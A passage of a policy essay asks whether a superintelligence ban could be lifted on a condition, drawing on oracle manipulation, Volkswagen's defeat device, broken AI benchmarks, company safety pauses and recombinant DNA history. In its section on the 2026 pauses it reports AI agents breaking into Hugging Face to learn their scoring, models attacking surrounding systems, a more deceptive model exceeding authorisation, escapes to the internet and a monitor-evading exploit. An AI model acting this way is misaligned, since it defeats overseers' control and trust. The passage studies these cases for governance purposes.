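The sums are much larger for a ban. If a permit is worth $10 billion, the people who judge the unlock condition need to have more than that to lose, or the developer needs to be almost certain of getting caught. Only a few very rich organisations could afford to take part with deposits that large. A government that wants superintelligence for military reasons may not care about the money, in which case no deposit is large enough.

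### False reports and manufactured facts

The Mango Markets case shows that an attacker may not need to tamper with the oracle. Mango was a trading platform run by smart contracts that let users borrow against the current market value of their holdings. In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg took a large position linked to Mango's own token, MNGO, and drove up the token's price on other exchanges. This raised the apparent value of his position, which he used to take out about $110 million without needing anyone's approval. The price feed was accurate, but Eisenberg's own trading had produced the price.

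A jury convicted Eisenberg in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. According to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*, his lawyers had called the scheme a "successful, legal trading strategy" that the platform allowed. In May 2025, the judge threw out all three convictions. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that the judge acquitted him on one charge because the evidence didn't show that he had made false representations to Mango. Prosecutors had brought the other two charges in the wrong district and could still retry him on them.

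The ruling didn't establish that anything the code permits is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court did not consider Mango's code relevant to whether Eisenberg had manipulated prices on other platforms. Still, a developer could use a trick to meet an unlock condition without lying to anyone, and prosecutors relying on ordinary fraud law might run into the same difficulty. A law creating a ban would need to make manipulating the unlock condition an offence in itself.

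Physical measurements are open to the same kind of attack. In April 2026, Polymarket settled bets on the highest temperature in Paris using a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 15 April, the reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, after a similar jump on 6 April. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* puts the combined bets for the two days at roughly $1.4 million. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winnings of $14,000 on 6 April and $20,000 on 15 April. Members of a weather forum speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, and the French weather service complained to the police about tampering, but nobody had confirmed the cause.

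Independent meteorologists noticed the anomaly. One was monitoring the station because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically on its readings, and he saw that the humidity had plunged at the same moment. An attacker who can fake one measurement may not think to fake the others that should change with it, so a judge is better off with several kinds of evidence than with five copies of the same kind. Polymarket responded by switching to another airport's data, which did not address the general problem.

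Polymarket had a better remedy for its short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices, which now use the average price over 30 or 60 seconds. Assodigitale's *Polymarket introduce prezzi mediati per i mercati crypto a breve termine* describes a study by researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University, who found unusually large Bitcoin orders in the last seconds before bets settled. They identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in periods they classed as probably manipulated, though they did not prove intent or show that the same people had placed the orders and the bets. With an average, an attacker has to hold the price up for longer. For the same reason, a five-year record of AI incidents should be harder to fake than one audit, provided that people are watching throughout.

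Sometimes the condition specifies an unreliable source. Another Polymarket question was whether Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency would "cut $3 billion of DEI contracts before March", and the rules specified a tracking website as the evidence. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that the website showed more than $3 billion, but that the figure was based on the department's own false claims. UMA's voters had to decide whether to follow the written rule or go by what had actually been cut.

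Voters can also approve a false claim. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million at stake, "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?", settled as "Yes", although the two governments did not sign a minerals deal until 30 April. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, a single actor had used 25% of the voting power. That is far short of a majority, but other voters had a reason to join the side that looked likely to win.

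### When the facts are clear and the words are not

The best-known dispute of 2025 was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had appeared in a "suit" between 22 May and 30 June. People traded more than $200 million on the question. No facts were hidden. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. Others disagreed because the pieces didn't match and he had no tie. Token holders decided on "No", and traders complained that a few large holders had imposed a subjective reading. UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation.

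Everyone had seen the same photographs, so a better sensor would not have helped. The word "suit" has borderline cases, and a more precise definition would have been easy to write if anyone had foreseen the outfit.

In June 2026, people disputed the outcome of the Polymarket market "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?", which had more than $60 million in trades. The company, now called Strategy, sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket added a note saying that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and the market settled as "No" after a vote, even though the sale had taken place in time.

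The sample clause has the same ambiguity. Suppose a serious incident happens in the last month of the five years and the company reveals it two months later. The five years should start again if the date of the incident counts, but if the date of confirmation counts, the ban has already lifted and the company has gained by staying quiet. Drafters could avoid this by using the date of the incident and waiting another year for late reports before lifting the ban.

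The largest dispute of 2026 was over a peace agreement between the United States and Iran. Daily Tribune's *Crypto bettors divided over U.S.-Iran peace agreement* (2026) reports more than $345 million in bets on whether and when the countries would reach one. To count, a deal had to state expressly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, according to Ámbito's *El acuerdo entre EEUU e Irán dejó en suspenso millones de dólares*. In mid-June, the two governments announced an arrangement. One description of it included an immediate and permanent end to military operations, but the arrangement reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days, and nobody had yet signed a document.

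Two days after the deadline, President Trump said the United States would start bombing again if he didn't like the memorandum. Yet while the vote on one $120 million Polymarket contract was under way, more than 99% of the voting power supported "Yes", according to the Turkish report *Trump'ın tek bir cümlesi Polymarket'teki 120 milyon dolarlık pazarı karıştırdı*. NEWSru.co.il pointed out in July that the memorandum was temporary, since it committed the two sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days (*Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе*, 2026).

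This case is probably the closest parallel to a ban. Whether hostilities have permanently ceased is a claim about the future, so nobody could observe it on the day of the vote. Voters could only check whether officials had said so. "This system is safe" is also a claim about the future, and a judge could easily end up checking only whether the right people have announced it.

A condition can also omit a possible outcome. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, where the organisers declared two winners. The contract allowed only one outcome to be true, so no available answer matched the result.

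### How common disputes are

Disputed cases are a small fraction of the total. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 4,334 disputes among 2,123,464 claims submitted to UMA by the start of September 2026, or about 0.2%. Polymarket reports that 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. Wen and colleagues, using data up to October 2025, found 558 disputed events out of 140,582, or about 0.4%.

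Most markets, however, are easy to settle. Jia and colleagues classify about 357,000 as sports and 243,000 as cryptocurrency, compared with 47,000 as politics. Politics accounts for a fifth of the disputes in Wen and colleagues' data, and sports for just under a third. Together, the two studies suggest that a political market is about five times as likely as a sports market to end in a dispute. This estimate is rough because the studies cover different periods and may sort markets differently. But a question about scientific consensus on superintelligence is much more like a political question than a sports one.

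Disputes are also concentrated in high-volume markets. The 558 disputed events had a combined volume of $972 million, or about $1.7 million each. By September 2026, Polymarket as a whole had about $110 billion in trades across 2.37 million markets, or about $46,000 each, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026). Even without the suit market, the disputed events were about 30 times as large as that average. The comparison is again imprecise, but it makes sense that people argue more when more is at stake, and few decisions would have higher stakes than whether to permit building superintelligence.

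The dispute rate doesn't measure how often the result is wrong. Some challenges come from people who lost and want a different answer, while a heated thermometer or a manipulated price may go unchallenged because the oracle has correctly reported a false reading. Losses from manipulation are better documented in decentralised finance, where smart contracts handle loans and trades. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* cites losses of over $400 million from 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, and Mango's loss equals more than a quarter of that.

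Drafters may struggle to recognise in advance which conditions will cause disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four AI models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had ended in a dispute, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from later events and conflicting evidence rather than visibly bad drafting. Newer models or experienced lawyers might do better, but the rule in the Strategy market probably looked clear until someone disclosed a sale one day after the deadline.

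### Who gets to vote

Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, found that the ten largest wallets had more than half the votes in most disputes. In nearly one dispute in five over the previous year, at least one voter had a financial stake in the bet. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money.

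One voter who bet on disputes he was judging defended the practice by arguing that people without money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research, and that the choice is between traders with a conflict of interest and "morons with no conflict of interest". His argument is self-serving but not entirely wrong. The same problem would affect a panel on AI safety, since many of the people best able to judge a frontier system work for companies that want permission to build one. A regulator can pay independent experts to study a case properly, which UMA does not do, but it has to train and keep them.

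Outsourcing also made it less clear who was responsible. Polymarket's staff settled disputes themselves until early 2022, and the company's terms now say it isn't responsible for how contracts resolve. It has occasionally overruled UMA and often issues clarifications, so it can intervene but has no duty to. From November 2026, Polymarket plans to move new markets to contracts that can use several oracles, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). Polymarket could then match each question to a suitable source, but someone will still have to interpret ambiguous terms, such as what counts as a suit.

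### How far the comparison goes

Self-executing contracts most resemble an AI-enforced ban in their incentives. In both cases, the action follows automatically from a finding, people stand to gain from a particular answer, and a mistake is hard to reverse once the program has acted. In each of the disputed Polymarket cases, automatic execution moved human discretion to the people who decided what the program would treat as true.

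An AI enforcer would have a big advantage over a smart contract because it could gather its own evidence. It could have compared the Paris temperature with the humidity and with readings from nearby stations. In the case of the government cuts, it could have checked the website's figures against actual contracts. But people would then depend on the enforcer as a single source of data. Publishing the evidence would let outsiders check it, as the French meteorologists did, although some evidence about dangerous AI systems would have to stay secret.

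It could also take a condition's purpose into account. This might have helped in the Strategy case if the purpose was to predict the company's behaviour rather than the date of its paperwork. Considering purpose helps less when people disagree about what it is, and UMA's voters were already free to argue about it. In a dispute over a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, 87% of the votes were for counting Israel's truce with the Lebanese government. Some traders who had read the rules literally thought this was plainly wrong. AI models that searched the web agreed with UMA's final decision in up to 90% of disputes, but that doesn't show that either was right.

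The comparison is too favourable to a ban in two ways. Token voting works because the answer is usually public and obvious, so each voter expects the others to choose it. The safety of a new AI system is neither public nor obvious, and if nobody can observe it directly, voters might agree on whatever the leading company or the most confident expert says. There may also be no later point when everyone learns the answer, as there is after a match or an election, so judges could keep making the same mistake without finding out.

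The other difference is compensation. *SoK* calls the law the ultimate backstop for prediction markets, because a court can't prevent a wrong outcome but can order payment to the people harmed. Polymarket can therefore reasonably let a claim stand when nobody objects, since an occasional error costs some people money and everyone else gets a quick result. If a ban is lifted on a false claim, there might be nobody left to pay or to sue. A ban should reverse UMA's default and stay in force when nobody has examined a developer's claim.

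## What happens when passing a test opens a gate

Carmakers and AI companies often have to pass a test before they can sell a product or continue a project. No regulator has had to rule on superintelligence, but these cases show how people behave when a valuable permission depends on a measurement.

### A car that recognised the laboratory

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car model in the United States. Much of the evidence that the car meets pollution limits comes from laboratory tests, in which it runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

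Volkswagen installed software that could detect when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and made them less effective in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). The company admitted putting it in nearly half a million cars (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). The laboratory's instruments were accurate, but the cars polluted more on the road than they did during the test.

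Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, which had little effect. Regulators then refused to certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. MPR News' *Volkswagen used 'defeat device' to skirt emissions rules, EPA says* (2015) reports that the company admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after regulators confronted it with test results.

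The researchers could do this because anyone can hire a car and drive it. Outsiders can't do the same with an AI model that its developer hasn't released. The regulators also had leverage, because Volkswagen needed a new certificate for each model year. If a ban is lifted permanently, that leverage disappears because the developer needs no further approval.

The five-year record in the sample clause might not have caught Volkswagen either. The California Air Resources Board's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covers model years 2009 to 2015, so the oldest cars had been on the road for more than five years when the violation became public.

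### Benchmarks that stopped measuring ability

Volkswagen set out to deceive its regulators. A test can also become unreliable when nobody is trying to cheat, as happened with two widely used AI benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems based on real faults in open-source software. A model receives the code and a description of the fault, and it passes if its repair satisfies tests it can't see. High scores help companies sell their models. They also affected safety decisions, because OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to do such work autonomously as a key part of one of the company's risk levels.

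Three engineers reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems for SWE-bench Verified. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 audited problems. The 138 were those that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so the share for the whole set is probably lower. In one problem, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. In another, the description covered one fault but the tests covered three.

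About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%.

Some models did have inside knowledge, because companies train them on public code that includes the original repairs. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce some of the problem texts or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

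For a regulator, the two faults have opposite effects. If a ban lifts only when a model lacks some dangerous ability, tests that reject correct answers would make the model look safer than it is, and the ban could be lifted wrongly. Memorised answers would make the model look more dangerous than it is and could delay the lifting needlessly. Someone has to audit individual problems to find out which effect is larger.

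OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with human supervision classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while experienced engineers classed 34.1% as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

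If about 70% of the tasks were sound, the best model, which scored 80.3%, must also have passed many broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial repair could pass. Others had hidden requirements that a model might have guessed or remembered.

These audits are encouraging in one respect, because AI agents helped find faults that would once have cost too much to look for. But OpenAI abandoned both benchmarks within a year, and a ban might have to rely on its tests for decades. Whoever drafts an unlock condition should therefore give somebody the power to retire a test, and require the ban to stay in force until the test is replaced.

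### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies also have rules against proceeding unless a condition is met. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity. For a "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development.

The company that wants to proceed writes these rules, collects the evidence and decides whether it has complied. The history of these rules is therefore good evidence of how well conditions work when an interested party judges compliance, but not of how well they would work with an independent judge.

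The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. It required the company to introduce a matching set of safeguards if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures.

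The rule had some effect while compliance was affordable. Anthropic developed classifiers that block dangerous chemical and biological content, and in May 2025 it activated the third of its safety levels. But version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
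- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels by itself. A RAND report had described the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts must review. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

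People disagreed about whether this broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside Anthropic, says that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. It accepts that people could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise. A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders consider the commitments broken and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises.

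The defence is probably right about the text, but the critics are correct that people relied on more than that. How firmly a condition binds depends on how it can be changed, and Anthropic controlled the procedure for changing it. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

A ban that bound every developer would remove two of Anthropic's three difficulties. Competitors couldn't overtake a company that waited, and no stronger model would appear halfway through a laboratory trial. Results could still be ambiguous, but an inconclusive trial would leave the ban in force. Anthropic similarly introduced safeguards for models that had only come close to a threshold.

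### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its own work several times. Each time, it forbade a kind of training or use until it was satisfied with the safeguards, so the pauses resemble small bans with unlock conditions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests hadn't predicted. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. In July, AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how they were scored, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

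OpenAI responded to the break-in with longer pauses. It also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

| What OpenAI stopped | What it did or wanted first | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Harden and attack its research environments, and extend monitoring | Two weeks |
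| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Get more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, and set stricter security requirements | Until 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an incident on 20 September | Have AI agents try to escape, then repair the flaws they found | 11 days |

None of the published conditions included a number, and OpenAI itself decided when it had met them. One condition also seems to have changed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the largest run was on hold pending more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted once new safety and security requirements were in place.

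*Path to Astra* does report evidence of alignment. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face break-in and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date but did not say whether this was the evidence it had been waiting for.

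That result did not carry over to the next version. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI cancelled the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model wouldn't have been good for users, so safety and commercial interest both favoured cancelling. The decision is therefore little evidence of what the company would do with a model that was dangerous but very attractive to customers.

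The September pause began 23 days after the largest run restarted. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that a research model in training had used a faulty setting in the internet's address system to get limited access to the outside world. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

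That standard is rather weak, because a capable agent may find a route that isn't trivial. The statement also came more than three weeks after training had resumed, so outsiders had no chance to object. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found an exploit in OpenAI's systems that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

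An outside check would have taken longer. At the pace of the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case, six people working full-time would have needed nearly three weeks. Adding that to the September pause would have made it nearly three times as long. The extra delay seems modest, although OpenAI could reasonably reply that its rivals weren't accepting the same delay.

Anthropic judged its own risks differently. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its report were followed. At the end of that month, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It later delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, by six weeks for new advanced models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*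 (2026) reports that Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Because each company sets its own conditions, outsiders can't easily tell whether one was too cautious or the other too relaxed.

The pauses still had downsides for OpenAI, which says the security work caused great expense and delay, and that monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors. It also reversed the burden of proof for serious alerts, so staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company can evidently make itself stop for days or weeks, but none of these cases tests whether it would stop for years.

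### Who reviews the safety case

On 28 September, while its training was still paused, OpenAI proposed a more formal condition in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

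The judges would be senior managers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto a run. The executives responsible for the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

Individual vetoes should reduce false liftings, since one worried person is enough to stop a run. But all the reviewers work for the company and would see much the same evidence, so they could easily make the same mistake. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use. The guidelines would also have developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and block models that do so too often, which addresses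 the trick Volkswagen's cars used.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The board committee is further from the people who want the model released, but it still belongs to the organisation it is judging. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. That would stop any one of them from changing the rules alone, though all three would still benefit from lenient ones.

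On 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass humans. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could move as safeguards improved. To pass the first threshold, the developer would have to show that it could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. This is close to a ban that loosens in steps, but InfoCom notes that OpenAI did not specify how it would be enforced.

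OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The text is divided into N pieces, and the model gives the i-th piece a probability pᵢ before seeing it:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely pieces. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

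Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare. One possible reason is that models divide text into pieces of different lengths. If one model had a perplexity of 8, a second model that predicted the same text equally well but used pieces twice as long would have a perplexity of 64. Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without crossing a threshold. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

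### The AGI clause

The agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft gave the two companies opposing interests in whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in exchange for rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights covered only what came before AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI, and its own board would decide when to do so. OpenAI's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, left the board plenty of discretion.

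In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to estimate than general intelligence, but they are a poor substitute for measuring it. A popular product could earn that much without being AGI, and a true AGI might earn nothing if its owner kept it secret.

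In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. OpenAI therefore no longer had the final decision, and much less depended on it. Regulators could similarly attach only a small, temporary permission to each finding, so that a developer would gain less by manipulating it.

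## Past bans that were lifted on conditions

A company that judges its own compliance can rewrite a condition when it becomes inconvenient. Restrictions on a whole field of research or on a country involve more people and are harder to rewrite. Three of these have a long enough record to show what happened after they were eased: the 1970s limits on recombinant DNA research, the US pause on funding research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and the sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme.

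### Recombinant DNA

In 1971, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Robert Pollack, an instructor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, feared that this might give people cancer, as Pollack and Cobb recount in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022). Berg postponed the experiment.

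By 1973, biologists could join DNA from almost any two sources. In July 1974, Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange) or to the DNA of other viruses.

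The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate methods to prevent the new molecules from spreading. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how it ended. Donald Fredrickson became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1975. NIH funded much of the research and also wrote the rules for it, so he is hardly neutral, though he is frank about the agency's mistakes.

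In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California. On the second day, James Watson, who had joined the call for the moratorium, wanted to end it, and Maxine Singer asked what had changed in six months. The evidence had changed little. Experts presented data suggesting that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria, but nobody had tested the feared combinations. The best new idea was to use organisms too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and some participants worked late into the night to design one on paper. On the last morning, participants overwhelmingly approved the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people opposed the final statement.

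By then, the scientists had replaced the moratorium with a plan to match each experiment's safeguards to its estimated danger, though neither part of the 1974 condition had clearly been met.

The scientists were also judging their own work. Berg had chosen the participants, nearly all of them leading researchers in the field. When a British expert on gut infections asked which members of one panel had handled organisms that cause epidemics, the panel admitted having little experience. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the halt to continue until the public could take part, but the participants never formally discussed it. In 1976, a protester at a hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up a sign reading "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*.

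NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. They defined four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed laboratories with airlocks (P4), and three classes of biological containment. The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* contains both a precise condition and a vague one:

- To qualify for the second biological class, a weakened organism had to let the inserted DNA survive in natural environments at a rate below 1 in 100 million.
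- Officials were to change the containment level "only if there is a substantiated change in the assessed risks".

The precise condition was practical to test because bacteria are easy to grow in large numbers. By the 3/n rule for trials with no failures, testers needed to check about 300 million cells and find no survivors, and a millilitre of culture can hold more cells than that. The test still depended on laboratory conditions resembling nature closely enough. The vague condition set no numerical threshold and turned out to have no test procedure.

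### The experiments of Rowe and Martin

At an NIH hearing in early 1976, the virologist Wallace Rowe said the risks were real and needed testing. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, urged NIH to run the most important hazardous experiments itself, in P4 laboratories, for evidence that could settle the argument.

Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH chose polyoma, a virus that spreads easily among mice and causes tumours in newborn hamsters but isn't known to make people ill. If bacteria could carry a tumour virus into an animal, tests with polyoma in mice should show it, with little danger to the staff.

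The guidelines required P4 containment for work with animal tumour viruses. Time's *Doomsday* describes an NIH trailer parked behind a barbed-wire fence in Bethesda, with airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets that workers could reach into only through attached gloves. NIH was also converting former germ-warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick.

The study had four main parts:

1. The team inserted polyoma's complete DNA into K-12 bacteria. They used plasmids in some experiments and lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, in others.
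2. They fed the living bacteria to mice or injected them. They also tested the recombinant DNA and the altered lambda virus separately.
3. They checked the animals' blood for antibodies against polyoma, which would reveal an infection. In further tests, they injected newborn hamsters and looked for tumours.
4. For comparison, they gave other animals the ordinary virus or its DNA alone.

Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the complete virus at infecting mice. Infection also depended heavily on the route. Injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less could infect a mouse, but eating microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not.

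Live bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid did not infect mice by either route. Some injections of recombinant material did cause infections, especially when the material contained two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself. So a tumour virus's DNA seemed much less dangerous in K-12 than in the natural virus.

The historian Susan Wright thinks the scientists chose an easy test. Grist, an environmental magazine, summarises her account of a planning meeting where participants avoided known pathogens partly for political reasons, and one wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment". According to Grist, some test animals developed tumours anyway. The weakened bacteria were a fair choice for assessing everyday research, since most laboratories used K-12, but a poorer one for assessing the worst case. The tumours are also hard to interpret,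 because injecting DNA into a newborn hamster bypasses the barriers that would protect a laboratory worker who swallowed some bacteria.

How much the results influenced the rules is less clear. Fredrickson records in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that opponents sued in May 1977 to block the study, and that a court refused in March 1978 to stop it. NIH's advisory committee had already published a draft of looser guidelines in September 1977, after experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed old and new evidence about K-12. The draft therefore probably rested mostly on what infection specialists already knew, and the experiments gave later decisions more direct support.

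The looser guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others, and set out a procedure for further changes, including abolishing the rules. Fredrickson writes that within six months the 1976 version clearly needed revision. The revision took two years longer because NIH had provided no mechanism for it and because critics used disputes about procedure to oppose the research. One benefit of the delay was that even the most determined opponents could no longer complain that officials hadn't consulted the public.

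None of the feared accidents happened in the 15 years after the 1975 Asilomar meeting. But Fredrickson thinks it would be wrong to judge the meeting by that fact, because nobody there could have known how things would turn out.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

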